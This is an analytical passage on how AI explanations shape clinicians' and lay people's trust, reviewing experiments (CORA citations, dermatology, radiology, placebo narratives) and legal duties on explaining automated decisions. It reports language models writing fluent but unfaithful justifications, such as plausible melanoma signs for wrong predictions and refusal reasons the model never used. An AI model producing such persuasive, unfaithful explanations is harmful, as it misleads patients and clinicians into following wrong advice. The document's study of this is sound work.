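Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues suspect the cause is passages that are on the right subject but do not establish the answer. Someone who sees the right disease and the right drug in a textbook passage may take it as confirmation without noticing that it doesn't settle the question.

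The physicians had reason to trust the citations. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the left column, so an answer with apparent support was usually worth following. In the other column, the physicians' scepticism preserved 23 right answers but also led them to pass up 33 corrections.

They would have scored higher by copying CORA every time. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so copying would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, but they would have caught none of those errors. Whether the extra right answers are worth missing those errors depends on how the errors would affect patients, which accuracy doesn't measure because it counts harmless and fatal mistakes equally.

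The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 23 decisions with apparent support and 79% to 100% for the 25 without it. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The cause of the gap is less clear, because the physicians judged the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, rather than being randomly assigned good or bad ones. A physician who already half believed a wrong answer might have judged its citations more generously and also been readier to switch, which could produce the gap even if the citations had no influence. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 15 physicians' answers would have changed anyway.

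For the same reason, part of the overall gain might have come from thinking about each question a second time. This seems to have helped little, since physicians never found the right answer in the 44 decisions where both they and CORA started out wrong. A second look sometimes did harm, since six of the 23 changes from right to wrong happened when CORA had also been right.

The task was also easier to support with citations than most clinical decisions. It consisted of exam-style questions with a fixed set of answers, and the researchers used only the questions for which CORA's search had classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the full set. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A famous name might have made physicians even more willing to believe a passage.

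### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The experiment assigned the type of explanation at random and gave people both right and wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* dates the paper's publication in Nature Medicine to August 2026.

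The lay participants looked at photographs of 12 skin marks and decided whether each was melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. An image classifier labeled ten of them correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that mattered to the prediction, a set of similar images, or a paragraph of explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

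With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

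Every explanation that increased the gain also increased the loss, and the loss was between 1.6 and 1.7 times the gain in all four rows. One would expect this if the explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors. The text looks best overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the text would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and the bare prediction would have lowered it by 3.0.

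The extra loss from the text, compared with the bare prediction, was statistically significant, but the four types of explanation did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

GPT-4V's explanations are domain justifications like those that language models write for SHAP tables. It had to explain whatever the classifier predicted, and it cited the standard signs of melanoma, such as an uneven shape, several colours and a ragged border. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in these texts. More often, GPT-4V applied a real medical criterion to a feature that was faint or only partly present.

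Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people did better with poor text than with poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, which suggests that the text's quality had little effect on how persuasive it was. When the AI was wrong, the text also weakened the link between how sure people were and how often they were right.

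The physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each image, choosing among hundreds of skin diseases. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient and attribute this to their training.

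That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A group that starts at 11.5% accuracy can lose at most 11.5 points. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 in total. If they did as well on those cases as on the rest, they would have started with the right diagnosis in only about 44 of them. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not change the accuracy figure, although the patient might then get a more harmful treatment.

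Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task gives better evidence that expertise matters. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Deferential participants were more common among students than among physicians, and among people with less knowledge of skin disease. However, this measure also counts people who would have got the difficult images wrong by themselves, so it overlaps with low skill. That overlap may partly explain why deferential participants scored lower before they saw any advice.

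Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The text helped them least, but the 8.1-point gap between the two conditions was not statistically significant. The text brought the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy, but it had the opposite effect on lay people when the AI was wrong.

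In half of the experiment's conditions, participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the other half, they saw the AI's suggestion immediately and later reconsidered the image with the suggestion hidden. After both rounds, overall accuracy was about the same in the two orders, for both lay people and physicians.

The averages hid a change in how people reached their answers. Among physicians who read the text explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, it raised that share by 8.4 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues also report worse results for both groups on the images the AI got wrong. In an interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu described the pattern as automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's answer over one's own judgement. The researchers recommend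 having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion about text explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases, each with a short patient history and at least one scan. One group worked without GPT-4. The others received its output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

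Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who worked alone (by 12.2 percentage points), those who saw the list (by 9.7 points), and those who saw a single diagnosis (by 7.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 support only part of that conclusion. Where the table has a range, the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

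| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who matched a right diagnosis | Radiologists who matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw the list, but no less often than those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The rate was 30% with step-by-step reasoning and about 28% with the single diagnosis, when its two rates are combined. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage over the single diagnosis because radiologists followed right diagnoses more often and were given more of them.

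GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Since radiologists usually followed its correct answers, this difference could explain up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It still had an advantage in a regression that used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, so it remains unclear whether the step-by-step format itself helped.

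These rates do not quite measure adoption and resistance, because the radiologists did not record an answer before seeing GPT-4's. Some of those who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 would have made that mistake without seeing its answer.

The list produced poor results even though it was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning, so length alone does not explain why radiologists did better with the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem to cover everything, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference of almost 10 points in accuracy.

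The same paper cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming an opinion, but did little when doctors saw them afterwards. This fits the finding that early advice makes people defer more, since deferring to a system that is usually right raises average accuracy.

### A narrative from the wrong case

If readers become more confident just because an explanation is present, its content should make little difference. An experimenter can test this with a placebo, an explanation that belongs to a different case.

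*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that used this control on narratives written from SHAP values. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also acted as the judges. No people took part, so the results show how language models respond to narratives and are at most a guide to what people might do.

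In the placebo experiment, the judges estimated the size of each prediction's error, choosing from four options. They always had the SHAP values and statistics on the model's past errors.

| What the judges also saw | Correct estimates | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The narrative for that week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| A narrative for a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

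The differences in accuracy were well within chance. The right narrative raised confidence by a statistically significant amount, and the wrong one raised it nearly as much, just short of significance. The judges were no more accurate in the experiments on how a changed input would affect the prediction, or on whether narratives about earlier weeks would help with a new week.

The effect on confidence was small (0.14 points on a five-point scale) and inconsistent. In an earlier version of the same task, adding the narrative to the SHAP values and error statistics did not raise confidence significantly. The test Lukassen and colleagues used also made it hard for a narrative to help, because their judges could already read the SHAP values it described. A person who cannot read a SHAP table might learn something from the narrative that a language model would not.

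The most worrying result came from an experiment with corrupted inputs. The researchers lowered the past consumption figures for winter weeks, raised them for summer weeks, and reran the prediction model and SHAP. The new narratives faithfully described what the model had done with these figures. Anyone who knows that heating raises electricity use in winter would have reason to doubt the figures, but the language models wrote about them as if nothing was wrong.

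| | Judges flagged normal weeks as unreliable | Judges flagged corrupted weeks as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Without a narrative | 5.0% | 30% |
| With a narrative | 1.7% | 15% |

The judges missed most of the corrupted weeks even without a narrative, and with one they caught only half as many and raised fewer false alarms. The narratives seem to have made them less willing to flag anything, rather than worse at telling good inputs from bad ones. This would still be dangerous in practice, because a monitoring system that rarely raises an alarm is of little use when the data go wrong.

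Some evidence suggests that people also respond to the presence of text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compares SHAP with a simpler attribution method that removes one feature at a time. Members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with the simpler method. But once the study controlled for format, the only remaining advantage was for the simpler method's text over the SHAP chart, so people may mainly have preferred text. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised non-experts' stated trust in an answer even when they were picked at random.

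These findings bear on the 63 clinicians who moved further towards advice that came with a clinical interpretation. Showing some of them a fluent interpretation from another patient's case would have revealed whether they were responding to the medical content or to the writing. The other patient would have to be similar, because a clinician would probably notice if the interpretation mentioned the wrong operation.

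### When a reader can catch the error

The results conflict less if an explanation is treated as a set of claims, because a reader's expertise determines which claims they can check. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the photograph and disagree, but someone with no medical training does not know how irregular a harmless mole can be. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, such explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to their performance on melanomas and on other lesions, by 2.8 points compared with an AI that gave none. This modest average gain does not show whether the dermatologists resisted more of the AI's errors.

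A medical degree does not always protect readers from being misled, though. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions to one group contained serious planted errors. About 70% of each group consulted it, and the group given flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. In the blood product study, the senior doctors were the most sceptical of a bare result, but adding a clinical interpretation more than doubled the weight they gave it.

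The task determines what readers can check an explanation against. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a mass in the liver can look at the liver on the scan. The physicians who used CORA had only a question, a passage and their memory, and many of those who abandoned a correct answer did so after reading the passage and judging that it supported CORA. A reason about patients in general is even harder to use to check a prediction. If the explanation for a low predicted risk of death is that hospitals treat asthma patients sooner, a doctor can confirm this without learning anything about whether the prediction is right for a particular patient.

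Tasks also differ in how good the person is compared with the system. Lay people, physicians and radiologists in these experiments were all less accurate with AI assistance than the AI was alone. Almost anything that makes people defer to the AI will then look helpful on average. Biran and McKeown's stock market experiment had a similar problem, since anything that made the cautious workers buy more shares improved their scores.

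Developers can also make a reason easier to check. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one way to do this, with 356 clinicians. The method divides a language model's recommendation about cancer treatment into individual claims and checks each against a source. A doctor can then find the one unsupported sentence in a paragraph that otherwise looks sound, which would be hard with a list of references at the end.

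As the title indicates, the method increased clinicians' trust. That helps if the recommendations are right, but the physicians who gave the 15 abandoned answers in the CORA experiment also believed a source supported the advice. Even when every claim in a recommendation is well sourced, the recommendation can be wrong for a patient, for instance because it leaves out a drug the patient is already taking. To show that this kind of checking improves decisions, a study would have to report adoption and resistance rates, and include some recommendations with errors that the sources reveal and some with errors that they don't.

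Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment for citations. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only share their subject, or with no passage. It would randomly assign physicians to these combinations, so a difference in resistance could no longer be due to physicians judging the citations of an answer they already believed.

The experiment would have to be large. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study, about one in 15, involved wrong advice given to a physician whose initial answer was right. At that rate, collecting 200 such decisions, or 50 for each of the four kinds of evidence, would take about 190 physicians answering 16 questions each. Researchers could run a smaller experiment by making more of the advice wrong, but participants who notice many errors may be more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually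 right.

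## Presenting the explanation and meeting legal duties

A reader has to tell an explanation's claims apart before checking each one, which is hard in prose. A display that separates the kinds of claim shows the reader which to compare with the patient's records and which to look up in the literature. The distinction also matters legally, because most rules on explaining automated decisions require an account of what the system did, and few require an account of why a factor should matter.

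### One explanation in two layouts

A narrative about the 75-year-old pneumonia patient might read:

> This patient has a 16.4% risk of death. At 75, the patient is more vulnerable because immunity weakens with age, and high blood urea shows that the kidneys are under strain. But asthma lowers the risk considerably, because patients with asthma receive prompt and intensive care.

All three directions match the SHAP values, but the paragraph could still mislead a reader in several ways. The remark about intensive care sounds like part of the calculation, so a doctor might expect the 16.4% to hold for a patient treated at home. The kidney strain sounds like a diagnosis of this patient. The paragraph also leaves out that doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia.

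The same material looks like this when each kind of claim has its own row:

> Estimated risk of death: 16.4%
>
> The model learned from hospital patients and has no information about treatment. This estimate is not suitable for deciding whether the patient can go home.

| | Asthma | Age 75 | High blood urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model used | Lowered the estimate. For the same patient without asthma, it would be 28.3% | Raised the estimate. At the average age of 60, it would be 9.7% | Raised the estimate. With normal urea, it would be 10.6% |
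| What is known, and from which source | Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, which doctors put down to faster and more intensive care. Source: Caruana and colleagues, 2015 | Older patients die of pneumonia more often. Source: study A | High urea often means failing kidneys. Source: textbook B |
| What speaks against it | Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. The lower death rate may disappear without hospital care | The search found no contrary study | Dehydration can raise urea in a patient with healthy kidneys |
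| What is still unknown | How much of the lower death rate is due to the care | How much of the risk comes from frailty and how much from age itself | The cause in this patient. Further tests may show it |

"Study A" and "textbook B" are placeholders for references that a specialist would have reviewed. The percentages in the top row come from rerunning the model with one input changed, so unlike SHAP values, they show how the estimate would change.

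The bottom row contains two kinds of gap. Nobody knows how much of the asthma effect is due to treatment, but a doctor can order tests to find out why this patient's urea is high. A display should make clear which gaps the reader can fill.

Some gaps arise because a model uses readings from only one moment. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, imagine two patients whose readings are identical at that moment, although one is recovering and ready to leave hospital and the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. The model gives both the same prediction. The bottom row could include the warning "this prediction does not account for whether the patient is improving", which a nurse at the bedside can often judge.

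This layout is a proposal. The closest test on people is the randomised trial by Adams and colleagues, in which splitting a recommendation into separately sourced claims raised clinicians' trust. The layout takes longer to read than the paragraph, but a hospital could show the estimate, the warning and the top row by default and let the doctor open the rest.

### Evidence for the design choices

Developers cannot rely on clinicians to notice when the top factor in an explanation is wrong. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Each clinician saw alerts that a patient was about to deteriorate, along with the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the main factor under one method was the vital sign that had triggered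 the alarm, but the other method did not list it. The clinicians did not see such conflicts as a major concern, as long as the alert was accurate.

That attitude is sensible for someone who has to act on the alert. But every alert in the interviews was correct, so the study cannot show how the clinicians would have treated a conflicting explanation of a false alarm.

A warning about unusual inputs belongs above the prose explanation, because fluent prose can make bad data look normal. If the hospital's software enters "normal" for this patient's lost urea sample, the estimate drops from 16.4% to 10.6%, and the narrative doesn't mention the missing result. A better display would open with "No urea result. The estimate is 10.6% if urea is normal and 16.4% if it is high." The doctor would then know that the test is worth repeating. Readers would soon ignore warnings about every missing value,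 so the software could show one only where the value might change the decision.

Putting the warning first is a proposal. In the experiment that best supports it, narratives halved the number of corrupted electricity records that judges caught, but the judges were language models.

Researchers have shown contrary studies to clinicians, but mainly to learn what clinicians think of them, as in the interviews about Yang's prototype. The CORA experiment did not assign citations at random, so its results cannot show whether contrary ones would help. Contrary studies can also mislead. When a study of patients treated at home appears next to one of hospital patients, experts can seem to disagree when the studies describe different people. Each contrary study therefore needs a label stating its population, as supporting studies do.

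The randomised skin experiment by Xu and colleagues provides better evidence from people for asking for the user's own judgement first. The order made little difference to overall accuracy in that experiment, so the argument for asking first depends on the cases where the AI is wrong.

Sokol and colleagues argue for it but report no user test. They write that most diagnostic errors come from flawed judgement rather than missing knowledge, and that systems which present ready-made conclusions compete with doctors' own reasoning. They name the two most common faults as anchoring (sticking to a first impression despite later evidence) and premature closure (settling on an answer before considering enough evidence). Both faults are also reasons against asking first, because a doctor who has typed in a wrong diagnosis may become attached to it. Sokol and colleagues add that these biases seem more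 common among experts.

The software could reduce that risk by asking the doctor for a reason as well as an answer. If the doctor writes "admit, because of the asthma" and the model lowered its risk estimate because of asthma, the software can flag that conflict. This gives the doctor something more specific to investigate than a difference between two risk estimates. This is also a proposal, and it would suit a planned consultation better than an emergency.

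### When there is no known reason

If a search finds nothing, the display should read "No known reason", because readers may fill an empty space with a reason of their own.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI has to be explainable. Opponents of such a requirement point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants without fully knowing how these drugs work, because studies show that they help. So "no known reason" is an acceptable explanation for a pattern when good evidence shows that the pattern is real.

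According to one reply in the review, a doctor who prescribes lithium for bipolar disorder may not know how the drug works, but does know which facts about the patient led to the prescription. With an opaque model, the doctor does not even know which facts led to the output. This supports keeping the model description on the screen when the domain justification is missing.

Blackman and Veerapen doubt that explanations are always necessary, since a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data even if the model is opaque. They also warn that a wrong result can come with an explanation that seems rational. Their points are a good argument for telling readers whose data the model was trained on, as the warning above the table does.

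"No known reason" can describe quite different situations, and each needs its own wording. These examples are invented.

| What the developer found | Wording for the reader |
|---|---|
| Nobody has searched | Nobody has reviewed the evidence on this factor. |
| A search found no relevant study | A search in March 2026 found no study of whether this factor changes the risk of death in hospital patients. |
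| The studies cover other patients | Two studies of people treated at home found a lower risk. The search found none of hospital patients. |
| The studies disagree | Two studies found a lower risk and three found a higher one. Nobody knows why they differ. |
| The pattern is well established but its cause is not | Six studies of hospital patients found a lower risk. Nobody knows why. |

Only the last wording should reassure a reader. The others leave open whether the pattern is real. When one of them is used for a feature with a large effect, the developer should look for a proxy or a data error.

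This wording is also a proposal, and it could do harm. Researchers study some diseases far more than others, so a doctor who treats a missing reason as a bad sign may distrust sound predictions about rare conditions. Giving the date and scope of the search helps the reader judge how thoroughly anyone has looked.

### What the law asks for

Four official texts, two European and two American, treat explanations in quite different ways. The answers in the last two columns are interpretations of the wording, and courts and regulators may read it differently.

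| Text | Model description | Domain justification | Would a plausible but unfaithful reason be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required | No, if it misstates the system's role or a main element |
| EU data protection law, after the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling | Yes, how the system used the person's data | Not required | No |
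| US Regulation B | Yes, but only the main factors behind a refusal | Not required | No |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Yes, the logic, the inputs and the data behind it | Partly, the relevance of the inputs and the sources | No, but it could be hard to detect |

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring, education and employment, but the article excludes one category on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

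Both items are facts about how the organisation reached its decision. A bank could satisfy the wording by telling an applicant that a model's score led to the refusal and that the 48-month loan term counted most against the application. It would not have to show that long loans default more often. But if a loan officer had overruled a favourable score because they believed that long loans default more often, that belief would be a main element of the decision.

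The right's starting date is not entirely clear. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on the wording alone the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

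But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have also been postponed. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems will count as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed specific sections and did not postpone Article 86. Until a court or regulator settles the question, it is safer for a bank to answer requests now.

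The European Union exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86.

#### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in a case about an explanation that did not match the decision.

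A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm gave the customer a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the judgment, published in the legal database BAILII, this information suggested very good credit, but the actual profiling had found that the customer could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

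The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The firm also had to explain how the actual profiling had produced a result so different from the one it had communicated. Because of the word "actually", a plausible reason is not enough if the model did not use it. For example, if the model had ignored the customer's addresses, the firm could not rely on a well-sourced statement that people who frequently move house default more.

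An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a year of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a complex formula would not be enough, because a customer could not understand it. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions the alternative of telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The top row of the pneumonia table gives this kind of explanation.

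The Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must be able to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice answered by describing what the explanation must contain. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A practical weakness remains, because someone who receives a false reason that fits the refusal may never think of complaining. The Austrian customer could tell that something was wrong because the refusal came with a good score.

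#### Regulation B

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, officially interprets this to mean that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

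The rule requires accuracy but very little detail. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, a lender can state "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, according to a copy of the regulation's appendix on CustomsMobile. An applicant who receives only that phrase learns which fact to check, but not what would have helped.

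Lenders may not tick the nearest reason on a standard form if it is not the factor they used, according to a parallel Federal Reserve text, also on CustomsMobile. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would suggest that it had considered others too.

Many fluent narratives would fail this standard. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models often presented a feature that had helped an applicant as a reason for the refusal. The lender's model did consider that feature, but not as a reason to refuse. A lender is safer if ordinary code writes the required reasons from the attributions and any added prose appears separately, where it cannot alter them.

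#### FDA guidance on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for a domain justification. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier, explains when such software is not regulated as a medical device. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four conditions set by law. One is that health professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

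For software to meet that condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what inputs it needs and why they are relevant, how it reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on, and how well it performed in clinical studies. Users should also be able to identify sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. The output should alert the doctor to missing, corrupted or unexpected values and to other known or unknown facts about the patient. These recommendations cover much of the separated layout, including the warning above the table.

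Evidence that an input is relevant does not show how the model used it. The FDA also writes that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to their patient. For this model, that means knowing that asthma lowered the estimate.

Under the FDA's approach, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, however good its explanations are, because doctors would not have time to review the basis. The FDA does not intend to regulate as a device a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, provided that the tool meets the other conditions. A tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment remains a device. A pneumonia model might or might not be a device, depending on how quickly doctors have to act on its predictions.

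A product would defeat the purpose of the condition if it explained a recommendation with a reason the model never used. But it could accurately describe its general method and still give an unfaithful reason for an individual prediction. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether it is faithful.
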